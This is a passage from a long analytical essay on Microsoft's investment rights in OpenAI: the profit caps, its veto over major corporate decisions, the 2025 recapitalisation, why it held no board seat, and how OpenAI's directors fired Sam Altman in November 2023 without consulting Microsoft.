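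At the trial, Nadella testified that Microsoft had never considered the partnership charitable, according to Republic World. Musk agreed, telling the jury that nobody gives away $10 billion as a donation, but he said the size of Microsoft's investment had alarmed him (Robertson, 2026).

Nadella objected, however, to the suggestion that the return had been safe. When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella replied that he should also write down "zero" or "negative". A negative result was possible because Microsoft had spent a good deal more than the $13 billion. According to GeekWire, Nadella explained that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams.

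Nadella had an obvious interest in stressing the risk, since Musk's lawyers were presenting the return as a windfall taken from a charity. But the risk was real, because in 2019 OpenAI had no established commercial product and had not promised investors a minimum return. Microsoft made a commercial investment that it could afford to lose, with other ways to profit if OpenAI succeeded. That is compatible with the warning, in which OpenAI told investors to be ready to lose their money but did not ask them to stop wanting a return.

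### The end of the caps

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, and did so in the recapitalisation of October 2025. Microsoft, whose approval was required, supported the change in a joint statement with OpenAI (2025). Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. This was already more than the original $92 billion limit, and it could keep rising with the company's value.

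OpenAI gave its main reason for dropping the cap in a May 2025 announcement, which Not For Private Gain quoted. It said the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant effort to build AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The cap was originally meant to keep wealth from going to a few early investors if a single company built AGI and captured a large part of the world's wealth. If several companies compete, each is less likely to earn such returns, and a company with a cap has to raise money against rivals that offer ordinary shares.

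Fundraising was important. According to GeekWire, a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the recapitalisation by the end of 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation, testified that the new company could attract a broader range of investment. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that the new structure would also benefit the charity, by funding charitable work in line with the company's revenues and profits.

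Not For Private Gain objected that dropping the caps would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received its $6.08 billion plus everything above $275 billion. Under the new terms, it holds 26% of the shares. If OpenAI's whole value were eventually paid out, and ignoring the annual increases, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement at a value of about $363 billion. Below that, it does better with the shares. At $200 billion, for example, it would receive $52 billion from its shares, compared with at most $6 billion under the caps. At $5 trillion, it would receive $1.3 trillion from its shares, compared with about $4.7 trillion under the caps.

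By late 2025, the break-even point was higher than $363 billion because the limits had begun to rise and new investors had acquired claims. It may have been close to the $500 billion valuation. At that value, the nonprofit probably did not lose much, and it gained a stake whose value did not depend on investors first reaching their limits. But it gave up most of the money it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful. OpenAI had designed the cap for that case, in which ordinary ownership would leave a few investors with a significant part of the world's wealth.

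The recapitalisation also replaced the operating agreement that had put the mission first. By default, the new company's directors need only balance its public purpose against other interests, including those of shareholders. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to state in the new company's certificate of incorporation that the mission came first. Otherwise, it warned, even directors the nonprofit had chosen might conclude that their duty in a particular case was to put profit first.

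## What rights Microsoft held instead of a board seat

Microsoft could not vote on who ran OpenAI, but it did have legally enforceable rights. From 2019 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for certain large corporate changes, such as a merger. This right gave Microsoft strong leverage in negotiating the 2025 recapitalisation, but it was of no use on 17 November 2023 because it almost certainly did not cover the dismissal of a chief executive.

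Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but as an investor in the for-profit company, it had a vote that outweighed everyone else's combined on some matters. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" and "no role, to be super clear". GeekWire reported those remarks in connection with the board. They were accurate about the board but don't describe Microsoft's rights as an investor.

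### The vote on Major Decisions

OpenAI described this right in an internal memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings. Under the memo, OpenAI needed its limited partners' approval for "Major Decisions", including changing the company's structure, distributing money to the partners, merging with another company and dissolving. Votes were weighted by contribution, so a decision passed if partners who had put in more than half of the money supported it.

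Microsoft's $1 billion came to 85% of the total. The whole pool was therefore about $1.18 billion:

| | Money contributed | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 85% |
| All other limited partners | About $176 million | 15% |
| Needed to approve a decision | More than $588 million | More than 50% |

Microsoft could have passed or blocked a merger against the wishes of every other investor, because the others held only 15% of the vote combined. Under a rule of one vote per investor, Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation could together have outvoted Microsoft.

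The other partners could have overcome Microsoft's veto only by contributing more than Microsoft had, which meant adding at least $824 million to their $176 million. Instead, Microsoft's share grew. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the for-profit company's capital.

Microsoft probably reached 98% some time after its January 2023 investment. If the other investors had added nothing to their $176 million, the $3 billion from Microsoft's first two rounds would have given it about 94%, and it would have needed to pay in a total of roughly $8.6 billion to reach 98%. Microsoft had reportedly paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion by the time of the firing, so its share may have been a few points lower then. It would still have held the veto, which required only a share above half.

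The June 2019 memo is good evidence of the terms, but OpenAI wrote it a month before the two companies announced their deal, and they could have changed the terms before signing. Later evidence suggests the right survived. Wetter agreed at trial that Microsoft had held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, and testified in a deposition that these rights covered the 2025 recapitalisation. If Microsoft had the right in both 2019 and 2025, it very likely had it in November 2023 too. Exactly which decisions the right covered is less certain, because OpenAI Global replaced the original partnership in between.

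The January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw, describes Microsoft's investments from 2019 to late 2024 but mentions neither Major Decisions nor any power over the choice of chief executive. This is only weak evidence about what the contracts contained, because the judge was deciding whether Microsoft might have known about a breach of duty to donors and did not need to list all of Microsoft's rights.

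One account could imply a broader right. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), Microsoft could participate in "major decisions" that affected its commercialisation of OpenAI's technology. Firing OpenAI's chief executive could affect that commercialisation, so on a literal reading, the directors might have owed Microsoft a say before they dismissed Altman.

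That reading is probably wrong. The examples in OpenAI's memo all concern the company's legal form or its money, not its managers. GeekWire also reported messages from the days after the firing in which Microsoft's executives, including its president and top lawyer, Brad Smith, discussed hiring Altman and who might join a new board. Smith would presumably have mentioned a veto over the dismissal if Microsoft had held one, but there is no sign in the messages that he did.

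### What Microsoft could block and what it could start

The limited partners voted only on proposals that came from the people managing the company, whom the nonprofit board controlled. Microsoft could therefore say no to a proposal, but could not put forward one of its own:

| Decision | Could Microsoft stop it? | Could Microsoft bring it about alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the for-profit company with another | Yes | No |
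| Changing its structure | Yes | No |
| Dissolving it | Yes | No |
| Distributing money to the partners | Yes | No |
| Dismissing or reinstating the chief executive | No | No |
| Electing directors of the nonprofit | No | No |

Microsoft could have stopped the directors from merging OpenAI's for-profit company into a rival laboratory after they fired Altman. But even with its 85% or 98% of the vote, it could not have merged OpenAI into Microsoft unless the nonprofit's directors agreed to propose the merger. Microsoft could also stop OpenAI from paying out profits, but could not force it to pay any.

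The veto was also in tension with OpenAI's stated willingness to merge with a like-minded organisation even at its investors' expense. Under the terms in the memo, such a merger needed the approval of Microsoft, an investor that stood to lose from it. OpenAI's managers could put the mission ahead of profit, but the published terms did not require Microsoft to do so when it voted.

Even if Microsoft had contributed all of the capital, and so held 100% of the vote on mergers, it would have had no vote on the choice of chief executive. It had no vote on the directors either. According to Luciano-Adams, Bret Taylor testified that even after the crisis, the outgoing board technically appointed its successor.

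Vetoes like these are common in start-up investing, where investors call them protective provisions. They let an investor block a few drastic changes, such as a merger on poor terms or a payout of the investor's money to someone else, but leave the daily running of the business to its managers. Microsoft was unusual in having these provisions without the board seat that a lead investor normally also gets.

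### The contract with the nonprofit

Microsoft's other important rights came from a commercial contract, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. Through its investment and this contract, Microsoft gained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could also sell such products itself.

Microsoft signed the agreement with both the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and the for-profit partnership, according to the January 2026 ruling. Microsoft had no vote in the nonprofit, but it could enforce the nonprofit's promises in court. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman, but his successor would still have to honour the contract. The companies amended the agreement in 2021 and 2023, each time giving Microsoft broader rights to the partnership's technology.

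Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees at OpenAI, and later one for every ten people OpenAI employed. If the higher figure had applied in November 2023, when OpenAI had about 750 employees, Microsoft could have had 75 people there. They could have told Microsoft a good deal about the OpenAI models it was building products on, but they would have had no reason to hear what the directors thought of Altman, which was the information Microsoft lacked.

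The agreement had a serious weakness for Microsoft, whose rights did not cover technology developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Before the 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, which would cut Microsoft off from future models.

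This gave the directors a power over Microsoft that the vote on Major Decisions did not limit. People disagree about what counts as "most economically valuable work", so the directors would have had considerable room for judgement. A board seat might not have helped Microsoft much here, because OpenAI's 2019 conflict-of-interest rules might have kept a Microsoft director from voting on whether to end Microsoft's access.

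### The approval right in the 2025 recapitalisation

According to the ruling, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, well before the firing, to address the difficulties of what he called OpenAI's "unusual structure". One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to reduce "private benefit risk". In charity law, this is the risk that a charity's assets serve private interests instead of its purpose.

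According to GeekWire, OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024, known internally as Project Watershed, to drop its capped-profit structure. The plan needed Microsoft's approval because it changed the company's structure. The SoftBank financing depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could do serious damage by delaying its approval.

The two companies had to agree on what share of the new company Microsoft should get in exchange for its capped claim on profits. That depended heavily on how much OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, estimated between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion.

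Microsoft's contracts limited it to a fixed sum, which is a larger share of a less valuable company. This helps explain why Microsoft's bank would argue for the lower value and OpenAI's for the higher one, the reverse of most sales. The original limit of $92 billion equals 52% of a company worth $177 billion, but only 26% of one worth $353 billion. This comparison is rough, because other investors also had claims and Microsoft's limit had begun to rise by 2025.

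On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum that gave Microsoft a 32.5% share. That share was worth about $115 billion at Goldman Sachs's valuation, more than the original limit on Microsoft's returns, but only $40 billion to $58 billion at Morgan Stanley's, well below the limit. The formula behind the 32.5% is not public, but on this rough measure the result was closer to OpenAI's position than to Microsoft's. The veto gave Microsoft a place in the negotiation and some bargaining power, but did not let it dictate the size of its share.

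The memorandum allowed 45 days to settle the final terms, and the recapitalisation closed on 28 October, 47 days after the signing. By then Microsoft's share had fallen to roughly 27%, from 32.5% before the effect of recent funding rounds, according to its joint statement with OpenAI. Microsoft had not sold any shares, but OpenAI had issued new ones to other investors, which reduces every existing holder's percentage. If an investor holds 32.5 of a company's 100 shares, issuing about 20 more to others reduces that investor's share to 27%.

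This dilution did not necessarily make Microsoft poorer, since the new investors paid for their shares. In a deposition, Altman called the $500 billion valuation "the willing buyer-willing seller market price".

In the wider deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new cloud computing work, which had let it take on the work before OpenAI offered it to anyone else. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The companies also moved the decision about AGI from OpenAI's board to an independent panel, and Microsoft secured rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decided. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon.

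The two companies revised these terms again in April 2026. They removed the AGI clause and allowed OpenAI to offer its products on any cloud, although OpenAI (2026) still described Microsoft as its "primary cloud partner".

Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. The veto may still have given Microsoft influence, because OpenAI's managers knew it could refuse and so had reason to drop proposals it would dislike or settle the terms before asking. In 2025, ten months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the closing. By the end of that period, Microsoft had agreed on its share and a large order for Azure, so it could approve the result without having formally refused anything. Musk's lawyers argued that this amounted to control. Wetter's testimony does not settle that question, because we would expect no refusals either if Microsoft left OpenAI alone or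 if OpenAI was careful to satisfy it in advance.

### Why Microsoft went without a seat

During the crisis, some people blamed Nadella for letting Microsoft depend on OpenAI without securing a board seat (Kahn, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, 2023). The evidence about why he had not secured one is incomplete and partly contradictory.

Perhaps Microsoft did not want a board seat. Nadella said so publicly, and Brockman told Fortune in a 2019 email that Microsoft was entitled to a seat but had not taken it. Nadella's remark deserves some caution, because saying he had never wanted a seat was less embarrassing than saying he had failed to get one. But Brockman wrote his email four years before the crisis, when nobody had that embarrassment to avoid.

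Microsoft's reasons for its first investment also fit this explanation. In June 2019, Kevin Scott and Amy Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead in training AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build, GeekWire reported. Microsoft could get this through a contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, and a vote on the nonprofit's board would have added little.

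Scott testified that Microsoft's checks before the deal covered governance as well as technology, finance and law. He had learned about the capped-profit structure over dinner with Altman in 2018 and found it "surprising and interesting". So Microsoft presumably knew that the nonprofit's directors would be in charge and accepted this.

Microsoft's lack of a seat after January 2023 is harder to explain, because it committed ten times as much money that month and was building OpenAI's models into its main products. The companies may have kept extending an arrangement that already worked. They amended the 2019 collaboration agreement instead of starting again, and Microsoft may have valued more technology and more computing business above one vote on a board that had never caused it trouble. This is an inference, since the 2023 negotiating papers that would confirm it are not public.

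OpenAI may also have been unwilling to offer a seat. Its founders had fought over control in 2017, when they discussed a for-profit company with Musk. Sutskever suggested giving Musk three board seats and the other three founders one each, but Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to emails described by The Verge. The talks collapsed, and having refused that much power to a co-founder and major donor, they were unlikely to give it to a company as large as Microsoft.

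Altman seemed to have this concern in mind in October 2020, when Musk complained about Microsoft's licence to the language model GPT-3. Altman replied that OpenAI needed billions of dollars and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise", since OpenAI remained free to release its own work. He was defending the deal to a critic, so he had reason to stress what OpenAI had kept. Still, the message suggests that he valued independence from Microsoft, or at least thought he should appear to.

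However, one seat on a board of eight would have given Microsoft far less control than Musk had asked for. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed for such a seat, and if Brockman's email was accurate, OpenAI had already agreed to it. The founders' wariness is a much better explanation for why Microsoft could not have had a majority than for why it had no seat at all.

Competition law may be another reason Microsoft had no board seat. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars competitors from sharing a director, and it could also cause trouble for a company that puts its own representative on a competitor's board. This was a minor problem at most in 2019, because OpenAI had no established commercial product. It had become a real risk by 2023, when both companies were selling products based on the same models.

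The best evidence that Microsoft worried about competition law comes from after the firing. In December 2023, as Britain's competition regulator began to consider whether the partnership amounted to a merger, Microsoft said that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits. In July 2024, while regulators were still looking at the partnership, Microsoft gave up the non-voting observer seat it had accepted on the board after the crisis. One would expect both steps from a company anxious not to look like an owner, but they are limited evidence of what Microsoft was thinking in January 2023, before regulators had shown much interest.

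Musk's section 8 claim over Hoffman never tested how the law applied to a Microsoft board seat. By January 2026, the claims left for a later stage of the case included several under antitrust law but none under section 8, according to a footnote in the ruling.

The last suggestion is that Microsoft avoided a board seat for accounting reasons. Under American accounting rules, a company that controls another must consolidate it, adding all of the other company's revenue, costs and debts to its own. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, so Microsoft had good reason to avoid consolidating it. Microsoft instead uses the equity method in its annual reports, under which an investor with significant influence, but not control, records only its share of the other company's profit or loss.

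A single board seat would probably not have changed how Microsoft accounted for its investment. A board seat is one sign of significant influence, and Microsoft already used the accounting method for investors with significant influence. The rules also distinguish the right to block unusual events such as a merger or liquidation, which does not amount to control, from the right to take part in ordinary decisions such as hiring and dismissing managers, which can matter much more. Microsoft had blocking rights. Accounting would have been a good reason for Microsoft not to seek the power to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but a poor reason to turn down one vote out of seven or eight.

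## How the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft

Microsoft could block a merger but had no say over who ran OpenAI, so the directors who wanted to remove Altman needed only one another's votes. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo decided to fire him without telling Microsoft, Altman or Greg Brockman, the board's chairman. Mira Murati, whom they had picked as interim chief executive, told Microsoft a few minutes before Altman found out.

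### How four directors took the decision

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, a partial transcript of his 2025 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever sought a conversation about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. One of the three outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, later asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman, with screenshots mostly from Murati, and a similar memo about Brockman.

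Toner said in a podcast interview that after years of withheld information and misstatements, all four directors "just couldn't believe" what Altman told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley agreed in a deposition that the incidents behind the decision to fire him included the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the board and a test of GPT-4 in India without a safety review (excerpts published by Heath in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*).

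On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also dates the vote to that day, and Piedmont Exedra gives the result as 4–0. So the directors had decided before Microsoft heard about it on Friday.

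It is less clear how the directors made the decision legally valid. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in 2016 let the president or any two directors call a special meeting of the board. Whoever called the meeting had to give every director 48 hours' notice in person, by phone or electronically, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to state the date, place and time, but not the purpose. A director who attended without objecting, or who signed a waiver before or after the meeting, could not complain later about short notice. Delaware's corporation law leaves the notice period to the bylaws. It also lets a board act without a meeting, but normally only if every director agrees in writing.

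If the four directors held a special meeting on Thursday, they should have told Altman and Brockman about it by Tuesday. Brockman's account of the firing, which he posted online that Friday night, gives no sign that they did. He wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). They could have been surprised even with proper notice, because the notice did not have to mention a dismissal.

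Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors could have dismissed Altman without giving notice. Four of the six could remove Altman and Brockman from the board by signing a written consent. Those four would then have been the whole board, so their unanimous agreement in a second signed document would have been enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They could have completed both steps in a few minutes.

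This fits Field's description of a document that all four signed, but the published evidence does not show whether they acted this way. The bylaws may also have changed by 2023. If the directors relied instead on Friday's video meeting with Altman, the vote may have been defective because they left Brockman out. The same four directors could have fixed that by giving proper notice and voting again two days later. Altman's return the following week removed most of the reason to dispute the vote.

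### When Microsoft found out

The four directors told Murati on Thursday night that they were firing Altman, giving her less than 24 hours to prepare, according to GeekWire's review of the court filings. On Friday she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. According to Brockman, Altman joined a video meeting at noon Pacific time with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Sutskever told Brockman about the firing in a separate call soon afterward.

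GeekWire reported that OpenAI published its announcement immediately after the directors told Altman he was fired. The announcement was public by 12:40, the time on Fortune's story *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023).

| Pacific time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Four directors sign the document dismissing Altman | Field |
| Thursday night | The directors tell Murati | GeekWire |
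| Friday, about 11:45 to 11:50 | Murati calls Nadella and Scott | Worked out from GeekWire |
| Friday, noon | Sutskever tells Altman | O'Brien |
| Friday, shortly after noon | Sutskever tells Brockman | O'Brien |
| Friday, between noon and 12:40 | OpenAI publishes the announcement | GeekWire; Robison |

The court filings' figure of 10 to 15 minutes is measured back from the moment Altman found out. Other reports appear to disagree because they measure from OpenAI's public announcement. Axios reported that Microsoft learned one minute before the announcement, while the *New Yorker* put it at about 20 minutes.

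The *New Yorker* and the court filings could easily be describing the same call. If Murati called at 11:45 and OpenAI published the announcement at 12:05, Microsoft found out 15 minutes before Altman and 20 minutes before the public. If the announcement did not appear until 12:30, the call came 45 minutes before publication, and the *New Yorker* was describing a later conversation or was mistaken.

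The one minute of warning that Axios reported cannot refer to Murati's call to Nadella and Scott. If OpenAI had announced the firing one minute after that call, the public would have learned of it about ten minutes before Altman did, and nobody has suggested that. Axios's source may have meant a separate message to someone else at Microsoft, or may have been stressing how little warning the company got.

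The figure in the court filings is probably the most reliable. Scott took Murati's call and wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of an email that Scott sent early that Sunday to help Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with a timeline. Scott's memory was therefore fresh, but he was helping to prepare the company's account of events. It remains uncertain whether Murati spoke to Nadella and Scott together, exactly when the announcement appeared, and whether the directors asked her to call Microsoft or she decided to herself.

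### Why the directors kept quiet

The directors were afraid that Altman would find out about their discussions. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He testified that he had not sent it to Altman because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Some directors had reason to think Altman could do this by changing the board's membership. In April 2023, according to Toner's deposition, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably leave. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Toner objected, and the idea went no further.

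In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that favoured the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, over OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Removing a director took four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman had two. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner or asking her to leave, which would have made three. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her as saying Toner should obviously leave. If she had said so, hers could have been the fourth vote.

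All of this comes from people who voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to present him as a threat. But it explains their fear that if Altman learned of the plan early, he might be able to remove one of the directors behind it.

Sutskever's explanation concerned Altman and did not mention Microsoft, but telling Nadella would have created much the same risk because he and Altman dealt with each other directly. In a January 2023 text included in the court filings, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella might have kept the secret if a director had asked him to, but he had a large investment to protect and could reasonably have thought that warning Altman was the best way to protect it.

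Microsoft was also involved in one of the incidents that counted against Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety committee it shared with OpenAI. The directors complained that Altman had not told them about the test. Asking Microsoft's opinion of a dismissal that rested partly on its own actions would have been awkward, although there is no evidence that the directors stayed silent for this reason.

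The directors' view of what they owed investors would have made it easier to justify not telling Microsoft. The agreements that OpenAI's investors and employees signed, such as the Aestas, LLC agreement, put the mission ahead of profit, and Toner seems to have taken this literally. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A director who could accept OpenAI's destruction was unlikely to think that the risk to Microsoft's investment entitled Nadella to be consulted.

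The directors apparently thought they should treat investors fairly, but not that investors should help choose the chief executive. When they learned more about OpenAI's start-up fund, which Altman owned, one of their first questions was whether it was fair to OpenAI's investors. According to Toner, OpenAI was lending its engineers' time and expertise to the fund's start-ups, and OpenAI's investors might not share in the benefits.

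The directors may also have underestimated the reaction. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. If the directors expected employees to accept Murati and carry on working, they had little reason to prepare Microsoft for a crisis. Microsoft's first public statement that Friday, which said the company "remains committed to Mira and their team", may have reassured them.

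Fear of Altman explains well why the directors didn't tell Microsoft before they signed the document removing him, when he could still have stopped them. It explains less well why they stayed silent between Thursday's signing and Friday's announcement. They had already told Murati by then, and if the document was valid, Altman no longer had his job or a vote on the board. Their silence during those hours probably had more to do with their failure to foresee the reaction.

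### Whether a director should have called Nadella

Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had been "pretty surprised, to say the least". Courthouse News reported that he thought a director should have contacted him before the firing because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Lopatto reported from the trial for The Verge that Nadella called firing a chief executive a big thing and objected that he got no details about why the board had done it.

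Nadella's testimony does not show that the directors had a legal duty to call him. He based his complaint on Microsoft's importance to OpenAI, not on a term in a contract. Microsoft's known approval rights covered changes to the company's structure and finances, and the directors owed their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit. The full contracts are not public, so they could contain a promise to give notice of a new chief executive. If they did, Nadella would probably have mentioned it when he explained why somebody should have called him.

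The directors had a duty to inform themselves before making a decision this large. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, so its likely reaction was relevant even to a director who cared only about the mission. But the directors owed this duty to the nonprofit, and it did not require them to ask Microsoft directly. They could have considered the risk among themselves or taken advice from lawyers. Sutskever's testimony gives some reason to doubt that they investigated much. His memo suggested several people the directors might want to speak to, but he did not recall any discussion about speaking to them.

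A warning would have been customary at many companies, though the custom is weaker than Nadella's testimony suggests. A lead investor usually learns of a plan to replace the chief executive through its own director. An important commercial partner without a board seat can more reasonably expect a private call after the decision and before the press release, so that it can answer questions from customers and staff. Microsoft was both an investor and a partner, and an OpenAI executive did call it before the announcement, but with barely enough time for Microsoft to tell anyone.

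OpenAI also announced the firing at an unusual hour for news that affected a listed company. It was noon in San Francisco and three o'clock in New York, so Microsoft's shares would trade for another hour. Companies generally prefer to release important news when the market is closed, and Microsoft would probably have asked OpenAI to wait had it known. Telling Nadella a day earlier would have given him information that could move Microsoft's share price, but large companies routinely handle this by restricting who knows and who may trade.

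Microsoft had not taken much interest in the nonprofit. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he was not aware of it having any full-time employees before March 2026 and could not name any grants or research it had produced, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*. Microsoft had worked closely with OpenAI's executives for years, but the four directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive. They might have been more likely to consult Microsoft if it had paid more attention to them.

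The risk of warning Microsoft depended largely on when the directors did it. Calling Nadella before they signed the decision could have stopped them from firing Altman. Calling him on Thursday night, after they signed, would have been less risky, though Altman could still have tried to change Sutskever's mind before the public knew. He might have succeeded, since Sutskever signed the employees' petition for Altman's return by Monday. The directors could have reduced that risk by waiting until Friday morning to call. Even two hours' notice would have let a director speak to Nadella personally and hear what he planned to do if staff began to leave.

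The board also relied on Murati to call Microsoft, although she was not committed to the decision. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and that she did not seem to understand that she had a pivotal part in doing so herself. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She was therefore poorly placed to persuade Microsoft that the decision was sound, although she had supplied much of the evidence for it.

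Giving Microsoft more notice would not have helped much unless the directors also explained their decision. OpenAI refused that Friday to say what Altman had been less than candid about, and Nadella still could not get clear answers when he spoke to directors afterwards. A call on Thursday night with the same vague account would have given him longer to prepare, but it probably would not have won his support. A call a few hours ahead with two or three specific examples from Sutskever's memo would have had a better chance. The directors had no duty to make such a call, but it was in their interest.

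### What a seat or a right to notice would have changed

A board seat did not guarantee notice, because the other directors were determined to act in secret. Altman and Brockman both had seats, and neither got a warning. Microsoft heard before either of them, when Murati called 10 to 15 minutes before Altman's meeting. Brockman learned after Altman did.

A director from Microsoft might well have been left out of the discussions too. Sutskever said he had discussed Altman "with the independent directors only", and Toner defined an independent director as one with no financial interest in OpenAI. A Microsoft executive would not have fit that definition well, even with no personal stake, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The four directors would also have had to consider whether the Microsoft director would tell Nadella, and whether Nadella would tell Altman.

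A voting seat for Microsoft would not have been enough to save Altman, because the four directors who removed him would still have been a majority of a seven-member board. The board would also have met Sutskever's condition for acting, which was that most directors not be obviously friendly to Altman.

Under the 2016 bylaws, however, a seventh director would have made it harder to act without notice:

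| | Board of six | Board of seven, with a Microsoft director |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed to remove Altman and Brockman as directors | 4 | 4 |
| Directors left after their removal | 4 | 5 |
| Signatures needed to dismiss the chief executive without a meeting | 4 | 5 |

The fifth signature would have had to come from Microsoft's director. Without it, the four could have called a meeting, which required 48 hours' notice, or removed Microsoft's director from the board as well. Removing that director would have been legally simple unless a contract guaranteed the seat, but it would have alerted Microsoft that something was badly wrong and insulted the company that supplied OpenAI's computing. The four would more likely have called a meeting, and they would still have won the vote. The seat would then have given Microsoft about two days' warning, although the notice would not have had to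 mention Altman.

With 48 hours' notice and a good guess at the purpose of the meeting, Nadella could have offered Altman a place at Microsoft before the vote. Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary where Altman could continue by 8:25 on Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the directors told him he was dismissed. An earlier offer would have shown the directors that dismissing Altman might send him, and much of the staff, to Microsoft. They might have gone ahead anyway, but Sutskever later said that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. If he had seen that danger on Wednesday, the board might not have had the four votes it needed on Thursday.

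Microsoft could have sought the same warning through a contract instead of a board seat. For example, OpenAI might have promised to tell Nadella two days before replacing its chief executive. But the directors could have broken that promise, and the dismissal would probably still have been valid. Microsoft could have sued afterwards, but it would have struggled to show how much money it lost by hearing late about a decision it had no right to stop. A court could have ordered the directors to wait only if Microsoft had learned of the plan some other way in time to ask.

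Still, the directors would probably have kept a clear promise to warn Microsoft, since breaking it would have exposed OpenAI to a dispute with its largest partner. The promise would have worked better if Microsoft had agreed in return not to tell Altman, which would have partly eased the directors' fear of a leak. A promise would also have spared Microsoft the competition-law questions that came with a board seat. Nadella could still have told the directors in those two days that he would hire anyone who left.

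## How Microsoft influenced a decision it had no vote on

About 60 hours after the directors told Altman he was fired, Nadella offered to hire anyone who left OpenAI. The offer came too late to prevent the dismissal, but it helped reverse it. Microsoft could not give the directors orders, but it could make leaving easy for almost everyone who worked at OpenAI, and without those employees the board would have controlled very little.

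### What each company stood to lose

OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. Kahn wrote during the crisis that OpenAI could not easily move to another provider because AI chips were scarce worldwide and its business had grown so large.

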